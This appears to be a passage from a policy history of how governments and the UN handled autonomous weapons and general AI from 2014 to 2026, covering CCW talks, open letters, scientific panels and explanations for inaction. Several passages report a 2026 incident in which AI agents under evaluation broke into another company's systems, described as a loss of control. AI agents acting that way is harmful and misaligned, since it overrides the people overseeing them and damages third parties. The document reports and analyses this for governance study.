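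Many of the same people worried about both advanced AI and autonomous weapons. Stuart Russell, who had co-written the 2014 article in The Independent, briefed the CCW. The Future of Life Institute attended as an observer, and in June 2015 it gave a grant to Article 36, a member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, to study what "meaningful human control" of a weapon would involve. On 20 October 2015, less than two weeks after Bostrom and Tegmark spoke at UN headquarters, the campaign held its own event there, introduced by Costa Rica's ambassador. Researchers had a much clearer request to make of diplomats about weapons than about advanced AI.

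### From informal meetings to an expert group

The CCW's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They take up a subject in stages, starting with an informal meeting of experts, where participants exchange views and the chair writes a report in a personal capacity that commits nobody. The next stage is a group of governmental experts, which has an official mandate and has to agree on its report. Despite the name, it consists mostly of ordinary diplomatic delegations. Members would need to agree on a further mandate before negotiating a protocol.

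Informal meetings took place in the spring of 2014, 2015 and 2016. Angela Kane, a former head of the UN's disarmament office, wrote in an account published by the Carnegie Council that Russell and other specialists urged states to act soon because AI was progressing rapidly. About a dozen countries then called for a group of governmental experts.

States agreed to form the group in December 2016, at the review conference that the CCW holds every five years. Reaching that agreement had taken two and a half years, even though the group had no power to negotiate. It was due to begin in April or August 2017 (United Nations, 2017), but did not meet until 13 November because some states had failed to pay their contributions.

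The first session confirmed that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that states remain responsible for the weapons they deploy, according to Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting*. The Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill chaired two more sessions in 2018. More than 80 of the convention's members took part that year, including the United States, Russia and China, so the talks let rivals discuss one military use of AI even when their relations were poor.

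### The open letters of 2015 and 2017

In July 2015, at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, researchers released an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Toby Walsh, an Australian professor of AI, helped draft it. Thousands of AI and robotics researchers eventually signed it, as did Hawking, Musk and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind.

The letter's signatories argued that if one major power developed autonomous weapons, an arms race was virtually inevitable. Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons would need no rare or expensive materials, so they would become cheap and spread to terrorists and dictators. The signatories were also concerned for their own field, fearing a public backlash against AI that would deprive society of its benefits.

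January's open letter on research priorities had requested nothing from governments, whereas the weapons letter asked for a specific international agreement. It could do so partly because it put the weapons years away, not decades. Unlike general AI, they were also an identifiable product that a treaty could prohibit without restricting other AI research.

The second letter, addressed to the CCW itself, came out on 21 August 2017, the day the postponed session had been due to open. It was signed by 116 founders of robotics and AI companies, including Musk and DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman. The signatories asked governments to prevent an arms race and protect civilians, but left them to decide how. Newspapers nevertheless reported the letter as a call for a ban.

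The letter helped the campaign by weakening the claim that limits on weapons would hurt the technology industry. Most of the signatories ran civilian businesses and would have given up little under a ban, so signing was a smaller sacrifice than it looked.

That November, during the expert group's first session, Russell and the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about tiny drones that use face recognition to hunt people. The drones need no general intelligence and have no goals of their own. They do exactly what their users intend, which is almost the opposite of Bostrom's central worry.

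### What states wanted

The UN's *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists the options that delegations proposed. States could negotiate a binding treaty, adopt a political declaration, clarify how existing law applied, or decide that no further legal measures were necessary.

The campaign counted 26 states in support of a ban in April 2018 and 28 by November. Most were developing countries with little prospect of leading in military AI, though the list also included Austria and Brazil. These governments would have given up less under a ban than the United States or Russia, and it would have protected them from weapons that only others could afford to develop. These interests help explain which governments made humanitarian arguments for a ban, but they do not weaken those arguments.

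The figure understates support for some kind of treaty, because a state could want binding limits without wanting to ban every autonomous weapon. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of developing countries, called for a legally binding instrument. In August, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty that would ensure human control over a weapon's critical functions, mainly selecting and attacking targets.

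France and Germany took a middle position. In November 2017 they proposed a political declaration stating that people must keep control over the use of force and remain accountable for it. A code of conduct might follow, along with a committee of technical experts to keep governments informed. These measures would not be legally binding, and a state that wanted autonomous weapons could endorse the declaration while interpreting "control" as loosely as it liked.

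In April 2018 China said it favoured a short protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots added it to its list of countries calling for a ban. But the ban would not have covered developing or producing the weapons, and China's position paper defined them very narrowly. A weapon had to be lethal, operate without human control throughout its task, be impossible to stop once started, kill regardless of circumstances, and be able to learn in ways that went beyond what people expected.

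No sensible army would want a weapon that met China's definition. A weapon with an off switch would have fallen outside it, so China could have supported the ban and still built almost any weapon it planned to. The definition also came closer than anything else in these talks to the fear of losing control of advanced AI, because it described a machine that could not be stopped and that developed beyond its makers' expectations. However, China favored prohibiting such a machine only when it was used as a weapon.

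Britain's definition, which the House of Lords criticised, also set a high threshold by requiring a weapon to understand higher-level intent. Russia objected that there were no working examples to discuss, while other delegations thought the weapons already existed. Each could be right under its own definition, so it was hard to establish even whether the talks were about existing weapons or future ones.

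### The American case against new rules

The United States argued that existing humanitarian law was enough if armies applied it properly. In its October 2016 report, the National Science and Technology Council said that some countries were confusing autonomous weapons with remotely piloted drones, and that "meaningful human control" was "an undefined term". It wanted countries to review new weapons for compliance with the law before using them. Its last recommendation, number 23, was for a single government-wide policy on autonomous weapons. The Council also wanted to develop standards with "partners and Allies", a group that excluded the United States' main military rivals.

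The United States had its own rules. Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012, requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve any weapon that can select and attack people by itself, both before formal development begins and before the armed forces deploy it. The weapon must also pass rigorous tests, and its operators need suitable training. As the Council put it, the directive neither prohibits nor encourages such weapons.

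The United States went further in defending the technology in two working papers in 2018. In April, in a paper on humanitarian benefits, it argued that automation could help soldiers identify civilians and aim more accurately, and that munitions that disable themselves leave fewer explosives behind for civilians to find. In August, it argued that the main issue in human-machine interaction was making sure that machines carry out the intentions of commanders and operators.

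That is quite close to the problem of badly specified goals in general AI. The American answer was testing, training and clear displays for operators. These are good precautions for a missile, but nobody had shown that they would be enough for a system far more capable than the people testing it, and the United States was not being asked in Geneva for such evidence.

The United States had a strong point that a blanket ban might have prohibited systems that protect civilians better than a frightened soldier would. But the law can apply to a weapon without commanders being able to follow it. A commander who cannot predict what a weapon will attack, or when, may be unable to judge beforehand whether the attack is lawful. The directive was also a domestic policy, so the department could rewrite it, and it did not restrain Russia or China.

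### The guiding principles of August 2018

The expert group had to recommend what the CCW should do next. The August session opened with an expert panel. In *A simple premise*, written for the peace organisation Reaching Critical Will, Acheson (2018) thought it was arguably late for yet another one. The last day ran eight hours over, ending at 1:10 a.m. on Saturday 1 September according to ICT4Peace (2018), an observer organisation. Many states had called for a treaty or a political declaration, but the group recommended only another ten days of meetings in 2019 under the same mandate.

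It did agree on ten "possible guiding principles". Several restate existing obligations, for example that humanitarian law applies fully and that states must check whether a new weapon would be legal. Under others, states should consider hacking, proliferation and the risk of terrorists obtaining the weapons, and should assess risks during design and testing.

The second principle, the best known, is that people must retain responsibility for decisions on using weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". This is weaker than requiring human control, because an officer can be legally responsible for an attack that nobody could have stopped. Delegations had generally treated human control as the core concept, according to the chair's summary, but the principles mention control only as part of a responsible chain of command.

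The Associated Press reported Wareham's complaint that the United States, Russia and others had blocked consensus and that the principles were not binding. Acheson (2018), in *Mind the downward spiral*, called the outcome a frustrating end to the fifth year of work. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the consensus two days later, though in November he said that machines with the power to take human lives should be illegal.

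The group's conclusions do not mention general AI. The closest passage is about machines that learn without outside data or evolve without human design, which the group said "have to be further studied". Delegates also considered whether a learning weapon might redefine its own targets, and whether people could interrupt it. Two of the group's principles gave delegates reason to avoid the subject of general AI. One warns against describing the technology as if it were human, and another says the talks should not hamper "peaceful uses of intelligent autonomous technologies". The second would have made general AI awkward to raise, since companies were developing it as a civilian technology.

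The following year the CCW's members adopted the principles with one addition, on human-machine interaction. France and Germany then presented the eleven principles as "a political declaration" (Article 36, 2019). They had wanted a political declaration in 2017, but the text they proposed then contained much more.

### Forums that could only discuss AI

Outside the CCW, the UN mostly treated AI as a tool for development. In June 2017 the UN's International Telecommunication Union held the first AI for Good summit in Geneva with the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs technology competitions. The organisers wanted AI to help meet the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which cover subjects such as hunger, health and education. A speaker could bring up general AI at such a meeting, but the subject had no obvious place among those goals, and the participants had no authority to agree on rules.

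Guterres published a strategy on new technologies in September 2018. It covers AI, biotechnology, blockchain and robotics, and is largely about how UN staff should learn about these technologies, help governments use them and encourage discussion of norms. It contains no policy on general AI. The strategy could direct UN officials but could not oblige member states to do anything.

Two months earlier he had set up the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, with Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, as co-chairs. Gill left the weapons talks to help run its secretariat. The panel's 2019 report recommended that people should be able to explain and answer for the decisions of autonomous systems, and that nobody should delegate life-and-death decisions to machines, which echoed the weapons talks. None of its recommendations concerned general AI, although its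 proposals for how governments might cooperate on digital technology could have covered it.

In February 2018 the United Arab Emirates, which already had a minister for AI, hosted a roundtable on the global governance of AI in Dubai, during its annual World Government Summit. The organisers invited experts from governments, international organisations, companies and universities. The title was broad enough to include general AI, and of these four initiatives the roundtable dealt most directly with AI governance. But the participants met to exchange ideas and did not negotiate for their countries, and no intergovernmental commitment on general AI resulted.

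### The weapons talks in 2026

The expert group could not agree on conclusions in 2021, and that December's review conference sent the subject back to the group. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* blamed resistance from Russia, the United States and others. The American delegation still preferred a non-binding text.

On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a final report by consensus, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). The report set out elements for a possible instrument but did not settle whether the instrument would be binding. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) urged states to use these elements to negotiate a protocol within a year. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting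 negotiations.

The review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without agreeing to that. Its members agreed instead to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028 (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). Nearly 100 countries had wanted binding rules, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement". Tegmark, who had briefed diplomats in 2015, complained that states had decided it was enough to keep talking.

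Both had a point, since the experts' agreed text could save negotiators time and the campaign's case had won over many more governments since 2018. But twelve and a half years after the first meeting, states had not begun to negotiate binding rules on weapons that were already appearing on battlefields. In 2016 the White House had assumed that measures against superintelligence could wait for warning signs. The CCW's record is a reason to doubt that diplomats would have enough time once those signs appeared, although they might move faster if decisions required less than consensus.

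### The UN's scientific panel

The UN eventually took up general AI through a different process. In 2024, member states agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create an expert panel on AI, and the General Assembly established it without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution (UN General Assembly, 2025) provides for 40 members who serve three-year terms in their personal capacity. They assess existing research and produce an annual summary that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" (quoted in CADE, *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, 2025). Governments discuss the summary at a separate Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026.

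This panel resembles the one Canada and France proposed in 2018. It could also help with the monitoring the White House recommended in 2016, and unlike an American interagency committee, it reports to every government. Its first report, in July 2026, described a dilemma in which officials need good evidence to govern AI but may get it too late to act. Co-chair Yoshua Bengio explained to a journalist in 2015 why he doubted the idea of superintelligence. The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* quotes him saying that science cannot guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm by itself.

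In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a brief about an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Bengio said that three conditions for loss of control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it.

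The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that people would stay in control. Beckstead and Ord had made much the same argument to the British government in 2014. Now a UN body was making it, with an actual incident to examine.

The panel has no authority to set rules, but the United States objected even to this limited role. "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies," an American representative said, according to the Inquirer. The representative added that authoritarian governments might influence such bodies. The panel's mandate also excludes military AI, while the CCW covers only weapons. A general system could have both civilian and military uses, but neither body is responsible for considering it as a whole.

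## Why general AI received little intergovernmental attention

By the end of 2018 no group of governments had made a commitment on general AI or set up regular talks about it. There are six main explanations: officials thought general AI was decades away, professional bodies called the fear of it misplaced, nobody could define the technology well enough to regulate it, rivalry made cooperation look disadvantageous, new governments took office, and worried researchers asked for research more than diplomacy. There is some evidence for each. A good explanation should also account for the differences between governments, and for the agreement of the United States and China to a joint declaration on the risks of advanced AI at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

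### How a subject reaches the agenda

In a 1984 book on American policymaking, the political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why officials take up some subjects and ignore others. He described three "streams" that usually run separately: problems, which are conditions people want the government to fix; policies, which are solutions specialists have already worked out; and politics, which includes public opinion, interest groups and changes of government. Officials are most likely to take up a subject when all three come together, a moment Kingdon called a policy window. Windows are usually short, and somebody has to be ready to use them.

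Perry and Uuk (2019) applied this model to AI risk in *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*, and counted AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol among the striking events that can draw attention to a problem. But people can disagree about what problem such an event reveals. A safety researcher might see AlphaGo as a sign that machines were improving faster than expected, while a minister might see it as a sign that the country was falling behind and needed a bigger research budget rather than a treaty.

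In the United States, the best opportunity to put general AI on the intergovernmental agenda came in 2016. AlphaGo had just beaten Lee Sedol, and Terah Lyons, who had worked on the White House inquiry, later told EY (2018) that Obama took a personal interest in AI. But apart from Wilson's very ambitious treaty, officials had no proposal on general AI that they could take to another government. The opportunity ended when Trump took office.

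Kingdon's model can explain almost any outcome in hindsight, because if a subject got nowhere, one can always find a missing stream. Kingdon was also describing a single government, whereas an international agreement needs policy windows to open in several countries at once.

### The distance of general AI

Officials who expected general AI to take decades had an obvious reason not to address it. An official who worked under Kratsios in a later Trump administration told the interview series Statecraft that a White House chief of staff looks about ten days ahead.

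Governments did not always neglect other remote dangers, which suggests that distance was not the main reason they neglected general AI. Tom Kalil, a deputy director of OSTP under Obama, gave an example in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2019), *Tom Kalil on how to have a big impact in government*. After reading about asteroids that might hit the Earth, he found that NASA was spending fairly little on them. He persuaded the agency's leaders to do more, with help from its deputy administrator, Lori Garver.

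Governments cooperated on asteroids as well. In 2014, following a UN recommendation, space agencies set up an international group to plan how to deflect one. The chance of a catastrophic impact in the next few decades was far lower than the chance many experts gave to general AI being developed in that time. But NASA already had the job of watching space, and the next step was clearly to find the asteroids. A meteor had also exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013, injuring more than a thousand people. No comparable agency was already responsible for general AI, and there had been no comparable incident.

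Finland provides further evidence that the expected arrival date of general AI was not the deciding factor. A report funded by its foreign ministry treated early arrival as a serious possibility but made no recommendations specific to AI.

Kalil mentioned another difficulty, which may have mattered more. He said policymakers find it hard to tell whether their actions will help over several years, let alone a hundred. A government can accept that a danger is coming and still do nothing because it does not know what would reduce it.

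### Sceptical experts

The AAAI and the ACM's AI group both told the White House that fears of superintelligence were exaggerated, but such advice does not seem to have been decisive. Finland's government came closest to hearing mainly from worried researchers, and it did not act on AI either. Japan's conference kept general AI in its draft guidelines partly because experts disagreed, while doubts in the EU's expert group reduced the subject to a footnote.

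Perry and Uuk, citing Seth Baum, suggested that some companies and academics had dismissed superintelligence out of self-interest. They compared this with the tobacco industry's efforts to obstruct research on smoking and cancer. Motives are hard to establish, and the comparison fits the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) poorly, because it called safety research urgent and asked the government to fund it.

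By 2023 expert opinion had shifted. That May, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Yoshua Bengio, a former doubter, signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Governments met at Bletchley even though other leading researchers, such as Yann LeCun of Meta, still thought the fears were exaggerated, so prominent warnings were apparently more necessary than a consensus in getting governments to act.

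### Nothing definite to regulate

The lack of an agreed definition makes binding rules much harder to write and check, but it does not prevent governments from talking. States discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for years without agreeing on what an autonomous weapon was. Critics could reasonably say that nobody knew what a rule on general AI would apply to, but that alone does not explain why governments gave the subject little attention.

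In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compared five sets of security arrangements for dangerous technologies and concluded that verification was essential. The treaty banning biological weapons has no formal inspections and failed to expose the secret Soviet programme, which defectors revealed. Under the first START treaty on nuclear weapons, by contrast, the United States and Russia could inspect each other's sites at short notice. At some sites, inspectors kept watch day and night and checked every vehicle large enough to carry an item limited by the treaty.

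In 2018 inspectors had no comparable way to look for general AI, but by 2025 researchers had a possible one. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals to regulate any AI model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. This is much easier to check than intelligence, because it is measured in arithmetic operations and only a few companies make the necessary chips. The EU's AI Act applies extra rules to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and an order that President Biden signed in 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶.

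In 2018, Brockman gave Congress figures on the growth of training runs that could have helped it write a rule limiting them, but he did not propose one.

Computing power is still an imperfect basis for a treaty. The limits that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Better algorithms keep reducing the computing power a given ability requires, so governments would have to revise any limit often. A limit also only identifies which models need further testing, and the tests are immature. Britain's AI Security Institute has said its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

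The governments at Bletchley met and made a declaration without adopting a limit of this kind, and they could have done the same in 2016. So although the lack of anything to inspect is a good explanation for the absence of a treaty, it does not adequately explain why there were no talks.

### Rivalry

American alarm about Chinese AI spread mostly after July 2017. By then the White House had already decided that superintelligence should have little effect on policy, so rivalry with China cannot be the main reason governments paid general AI little attention before that date. Rivalry also does not explain why allies did so little among themselves. G7 members had common interests and met regularly, yet their 2018 statement on AI did not mention keeping control of more advanced systems.

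Rivals sometimes agree to limits, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they negotiated the first START treaty while each had thousands of nuclear warheads. But hostility can wreck an arrangement that has worked for years. Wasil and colleagues describe how Russia halted inspections under a later treaty, New START, in August 2022. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine.

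### Changes of government

Turnover has only limited support as the main cause, because countries with stable leadership did not consistently do better. Japan under Shinzo Abe, Germany under Angela Merkel and China under Xi Jinping each kept the same leader throughout 2014 to 2018. Japan did produce the most detailed text on controlling AI, which gives the explanation some support. However, its conference weakened the wording on control while Abe was still prime minister, and there is no sign that Germany or China proposed an agreement on general AI.

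Turnover did more damage in the United States. In Nextgov's *This is the Job-Killer the Trump Team Should Worry About* (2017), Lyons said it was not yet clear whether the new White House was taking up Obama's report on automation. Three years later, OSTP wrote that Trump was the first president to name AI as a research priority. *The Great Deception of the 2016 RFI*, a chapter of a polemical book, contrasts that claim with the same office's announcements under Obama. The claim may be true in a narrow, formal sense, but anyone relying on it would not have learned of the 2016 inquiry.

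It is less clear that diplomacy on general AI was among the losses. Lyons was talking about jobs. After leaving office, Felten, who had led the inquiry, told Princeton Alumni Weekly about a project to forecast which jobs automation would affect. When Wiblin asked how often Kalil had thought about people outside the United States who might act on a problem, Kalil answered "a little bit of that but not much". These remarks show only part of what the officials thought, and Kalil was recalling his work in general. But they give little reason to think these officials would have raised general AI with other governments if they had stayed.

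Kalil also said that a policy can outlast the people who start it if career civil servants believe in it or Congress has written it into law. A nanotechnology research programme he helped launch under Clinton continued under the next three presidents. But Congress had not written the Council's recommendations on monitoring and diplomacy into law.

### What the researchers asked for

The best evidence for this explanation is that some of the same people made different requests about advanced AI and autonomous weapons. Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute wanted research on advanced AI, and they supported limits on autonomous weapons. Governments' responses roughly matched these requests. The American research plan included a paragraph on long-term safety, and weapons became the subject of formal talks.

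Kalil's recollections suggest why a definite request matters. Visitors often told him that their issue was important. When he asked what they wanted him to do, they said he should make it a priority, but they could not tell him what that would look like. He liked to ask people to imagine that the president had offered to telephone anyone on the planet for them, and to say whom he should call and what he should ask that person to do. Soares's suggestion to the White House about collaboration across borders would not have been specific enough to meet this test.

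Kalil was speaking about visitors in general, two years after he left government, so his account is not direct evidence about AI researchers, though it fits what they wrote at the time. He also thought people found machines that might one day improve themselves more abstract than the algorithms already making decisions about them.

Requests for research money were easier to satisfy than requests for diplomacy, which need another government's agreement. Kalil said AI researchers could make a significant difference if enough of them told the government to double its spending on AI safety and explained what to study and what it would cost. At DARPA, about a quarter of the budget becomes available for new projects each year because projects end after about four years.

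Some people in the field did not want governments to go further yet. Hassabis said, "I think it's much too early to think about regulation" (quoted in Brundage and Bryson, 2016, *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence*). The economist Andrew McAfee thought it was too early for any explicit policy on AI. People with this view often argued that AI was still in its early stages and that bad rules would delay its benefits. Cotton-Barratt, who was much more worried about general AI, also told British MPs not to try to settle the long-term questions yet.

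The other causes partly explain why researchers asked for so little. Many of them also thought that general AI was distant and that nobody yet knew what a good rule would be. A more definite request would probably have got them a meeting, but not necessarily an agreement. The campaign against autonomous weapons got meetings but no agreement.

### What changed after 2022

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, officials could try a fairly general system themselves. They no longer had to decide whether general AI would ever arrive before discussing it, because they could start with existing systems that were rapidly becoming more capable.

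The requests also changed. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute's open letter had recommended research. In March 2023 its new letter called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if they did not. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the world probably needed a "global regulatory body" (quoted in Thierer 2023, *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*). The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, then offered to host a summit, which meant all three of Kingdon's streams had come together.

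More than 20 countries at Bletchley acknowledged that advanced AI could cause harm through deliberate misuse or because its goals unintentionally differed from people's. They agreed that many of the risks were "best addressed through international cooperation". The agreement was not legally binding, but Britain, the United States, Japan and several other governments later set up institutes to study AI safety. In January 2025 the British institute published a scientific report with contributions from 33 countries.

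The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, although their rivalry had not eased and the United States had been restricting sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to the American restrictions, and they issued no joint statement. Six months later, Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Rivalry seems to limit what the two governments can agree on more than it stops them from meeting.

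Allies split next, at a summit in Paris in February 2025, where the United States and Britain declined to sign a declaration that France, China and dozens of other countries accepted. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation. The British government, by contrast, thought the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The change of government explains the American refusal better than rivalry with China does, since Trump had returned to office three weeks earlier and immediately revoked Biden's order on AI.

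Yet Trump then agreed to further talks with China. On 25 September 2026, after he met Xi, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In its statement, China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026), so the two governments may have different subjects in mind.

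In 2018, Danzig recommended sharing accident reports with rivals. Perry and Uuk advised against trying to interest a nationalist government in a bigger role for the UN, and thought cooperation between two countries on accidents might be more promising. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so by September there was also a serious accident to discuss. The timing does not prove that the attack led to the dialogue, but there had been no event of this kind involving general AI in 2016.

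### Whether governments were right to wait

The American Action Forum, a think tank, welcomed the White House's 2016 view that broad regulation would be inadvisable. It quoted Obama's remark to *Wired* that early in a technology's development "a thousand flowers should bloom". Later events give this view some support, since few people in 2016 would have thought of regulating AI by the computing power used in training, and a limit chosen then would soon have needed changing.

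Adam Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute, another think tank, argued in 2023 that a global regulator was still unwise and unlikely to work. Countries would not give up abilities that their adversaries were developing, he wrote, and trying to make them might restrict people's liberties or create new hostility. He also cited historians who thought regulation had slowed progress in nuclear power and aviation by preventing people from learning through trial and error. Beckstead and Ord's objection to relying on trial and error applies to this argument too.

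Thierer's alternative was informal norms and continuous communication between governments. Governments did less than this about general AI between 2014 and 2018, so even his case for restraint does not justify the lack of talks.

Others believed governments were underreacting. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) criticized the report for mentioning a comparison between AI and advances in mobile computing. He thought the evolution of the human brain was a better comparison, and guessed that officials had chosen the milder one to avoid alarming the public. Brundage and Bryson made a stronger argument, although mostly about existing AI. They wrote that policy includes much more than restrictions and can matter most while a technology is young.

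An earlier start might not have achieved much diplomatically. Kalil thought that Holdren, Obama's science adviser, had been important in climate policy partly because he had known senior Chinese officials since his time at Harvard, and they trusted each other. The United States and China both joined the 2015 Paris climate agreement, but in June 2017 Trump announced that the United States would leave. It could easily have abandoned an understanding on AI from the same period too.

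A new president could have ended a dialogue, but published research on how to verify an agreement would have remained available. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues still listed verification methods first among the subjects that needed more work.
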